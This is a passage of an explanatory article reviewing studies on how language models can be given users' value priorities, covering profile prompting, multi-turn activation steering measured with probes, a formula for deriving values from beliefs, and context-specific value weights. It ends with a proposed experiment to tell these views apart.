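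Demographic facts barely helped. The selected values worked better than the full profile, which suggests that a model needs information about which values a situation involves as well as how the person ranks them. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, but prompts had a similar effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Human readers noticed less of a difference. Fifty-one people rated the values in some of the responses on a scale from 1 to 6. The instruction raised their ratings of the selected values from 4.44 to 4.62 and didn't change their ratings of the others. They didn't rate responses from the two stronger interventions, so it is unclear how much of the jump to 0.522 a user would notice.

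The method worked least well for people who put self-enhancement values, such as power, status and wealth, first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model had been trained to give cautious, considerate answers, which conflicted with advice in favour of getting ahead. The model used to judge the logic also gave lower scores to advice based on self-enhancement or openness to change. Those scores may reflect the values themselves, since human readers rated the trained add-ons higher than the model did (3.88 against 3.41).

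The study's main limitation is that it uses the questionnaire both to instruct the model and to judge its responses. A response counts as good if it matches the profile, and nobody asked the 152 people whether they would have wanted that advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge this and say they weren't trying to predict users' choices. The results therefore show that a model can follow a profile, but not that the profile is the right guide in a given case. A man whose questionnaire ranks self-direction above conformity would get advice that follows that order whenever both values were fully relevant, including on legal questions, where participants in Re3Culture gave conformity more weight on average.

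However, a model that knows nothing about a person follows its own default priorities, so its advice isn't neutral. In this study, those priorities barely matched people's profiles. Users also fill in a questionnaire knowingly and can correct it. *AI and My Values* found that people judged answers based on weeks of chat to sound only slightly more like them than answers based on questionnaire scores. Until something better is available, a general profile may be a reasonable starting point, as long as the model lets the user overrule it.

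### When the model and the user pull in different directions

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested single responses, but a model that follows a profile at first may not keep doing so. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied ten-turn conversations. They steered one model toward a value while a second model, playing the user, argued for the same value or the opposite one. Each of the ten scenarios set self-direction against security or universalism against power.

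They steered three models using either instructions or changes to internal activations, and either kept the steering constant or adjusted it during the conversation, which made four methods in total. To track the effects, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly it is expressing each value. At each turn, they took the probe's score for one value and subtracted its score for the opposing value.

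Without any steering, all three models leaned toward self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the steering and the simulated user favored opposing values, the average score stayed on the side the model already leaned toward in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the steering or the user favored that side.

This count somewhat understates the losing side's influence. A user who argued for security might halve a model's lean toward self-direction, and the case would still count as a win for self-direction. The users were also simulated, and the researchers didn't check the probe against people's judgments of the conversations.

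The averages did not show how much scores changed within conversations. When Qwen3-14B was instructed to favour self-direction and the user favoured security, its score started at 2.10 in favour of self-direction, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. The effects of changing the activations often lasted longer, but this method could make the text less coherent. When Liscio and colleagues used the constant version to push Qwen toward security, and the user was pushing the same way, the model began to repeat itself. Its coherence fell to 25 out of 100, compared with 83.5 without steering.

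A correct profile could therefore lose its influence after a few exchanges, especially for users whose priorities conflict with the model's. Both studies found this to be a problem for people who care most about power, but their results on security differ. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found it easier to match people who put conservation values first than people who put openness to change first, whereas the models here leaned toward self-direction. The scenarios and measures differed, so a model's leaning may depend on the situation.

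### Working out one value from another

Even a questionnaire with 57 items covers very little of what a person cares about. A system can observe people's attitudes to only a few things and must predict their attitudes to everything else, including technologies and disasters that don't exist yet. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem and argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) that it is easier than it looks, because many values follow from others.

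For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never met the cousin or seen them around scorpions. He infers this because the cousin probably values their health. The inference also works in the other direction. If a woman gets a flu vaccination, she presumably values being vaccinated, and from that we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

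The term "value" is broader here than in Schwartz's theory and includes any outcome that someone cares about. In the formula, an outcome's value has two parts:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much the person thinks o changes the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to the woman and staying well is worth 0. She thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of catching it without the vaccine and a 4 per cent chance with it. The expected values are −10 and −4, so the vaccine's impact is +6. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, being vaccinated is worth 5 in total. If she believed she was immune, the impact would be 0 and the total would be −1, so she wouldn't get vaccinated.

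Her basic values are the same in both cases, and only her beliefs differ. This could explain why people's priorities seem to change with the topic. Someone may put rules first on legal questions because they think breaking the law usually hurts other people, and put freedom first when choosing a career because they think the choice mainly affects themselves. Their concern for others could be equally strong in both cases. A questionnaire that asks only about values would miss this difference in beliefs.

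According to de Font-Reaulx, common methods of learning values from behaviour don't capture how one value depends on another. They record that the woman values both vaccination and health, but not that she values vaccination for the sake of her health. If she later learned that the vaccine didn't work, a system with only this record would keep booking her vaccination appointments.

The argument is most convincing for cases like the scorpion, where nearly everyone's basic values support the same conclusion. It is less helpful for the conflicts in Re3Culture. To predict whether a woman will put her sick father or her career first, we need to know how much each matters to her, and the formula takes those amounts as given. The formula also assumes that those amounts stay fixed. If she values independence more for its own sake with colleagues than with her family, even a complete account of her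 beliefs won't give the right answer in both settings. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI system should help someone act on a value that rests on a false belief, such as a man who wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless.

### Priorities made for the occasion

Liscio takes a very different view in the first of ten propositions that accompany his thesis: "Value preferences are constructed at the time of the decision-making." Doctoral candidates at Delft must be prepared to defend such propositions. If the claim is true, a person has no finished ranking for a questionnaire to measure. When the woman with the sick father has to decide, she would work out whether he comes before her career using whatever comes to mind.

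The proposition is a single sentence with no supporting argument. It also goes further than the thesis abstract, in which Liscio writes that people's value preferences depend on context. Preferences could depend on context without being new each time. For example, a person might have one settled ranking for work and another for home, and use whichever applies.

Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose a way to represent such settled rankings. In their model, each person has a set of weights for each context. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. To score an option, the program multiplies how well it serves each value by that value's weight and adds up the results:

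A(c, e) = W(c) · G(e)

Here c is the context, e is the option, W(c) is the list of weights in that context, and G(e) lists how well the option serves each value.

Their example is choosing a route, with ecology and security as the values. Suppose a quiet road scores 0.9 for ecology and 0.4 for security, and a main road scores 0.3 and 0.8. On a leisure trip, a woman gives ecology a weight of 0.7 and security 0.3. The quiet road then scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, and the main road 0.45. On a business trip, her weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the main road scores higher, 0.70 to 0.50.

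The model separates what a value means from how important it is. The criteria for an ecological route, such as expected carbon emissions, are the same for everyone and in every context, and only the weights change. This would help distinguish a change in priorities from a change in what a value means. But the meaning of a value isn't always fixed. For one participant in *Value Faces*, security meant cautious wording in one relationship and data privacy in another.

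With enough contexts, such a model could fit any behaviour. If the woman took the quiet road at 9:00 and the main road at 9:01, the program could give her different weights for each minute. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of contexts, for example by grouping similar ones. They haven't yet tested the model on real choices. A single fixed ranking is the same model with only one context, so researchers could start with that and add contexts only if doing so improves predictions of choices the program hasn't seen.

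### What each view predicts

The different views of people's priorities lead to different predictions about what happens when someone ranks the same two values more than once. These predictions ignore slips and other measurement errors:

| View | The same question a month later | A question on another topic | The same question with new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking | Same order | Same order | Same order |
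| Fixed basic values and changing beliefs | Same order, unless beliefs have changed | The order changes only where the person's beliefs explain it | Same order |
| One ranking per context | Same order | The order may reverse, and stays reversed for similar questions | Same order |
| Priorities constructed on the spot | The order may change | The order may change | The order may change |

The 53 per cent accuracy from Re3Culture is hard to reconcile with one fixed ranking, unless the measurements were very poor. But it doesn't favour any one of the three other views, because all of them would predict low accuracy for a questionnaire that ignores the situation. Rankings were similar within one culture and topic, which fits the idea of one ranking per context. This could also happen if people constructed their priorities on the spot from the same question and much the same list of values.

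Results from other studies are also mixed. The students in *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* reordered their values only somewhat between settings, which suggests that a general ranking has some influence in all of them. Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots had a short-lived effect, which is easier to explain if people partly construct their priorities as they go.

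A better test would have the same people rank self-direction and conformity for, say, six legal questions and six career questions, with both values clearly at stake in each. Participants would also say what they expected to happen under each option, so that researchers could tell whether a change in ranking reflected different beliefs or different priorities. A month later, they would answer half of the questions again, some of them reworded. If a woman put conformity first for the legal questions and self-direction first for the career questions both times, and her expectations didn't explain the difference, she would have a stable ranking for each kind of question. If her answers changed only on the reworded questions, the wording would have helped to create the priorities that the questions were meant to measure.
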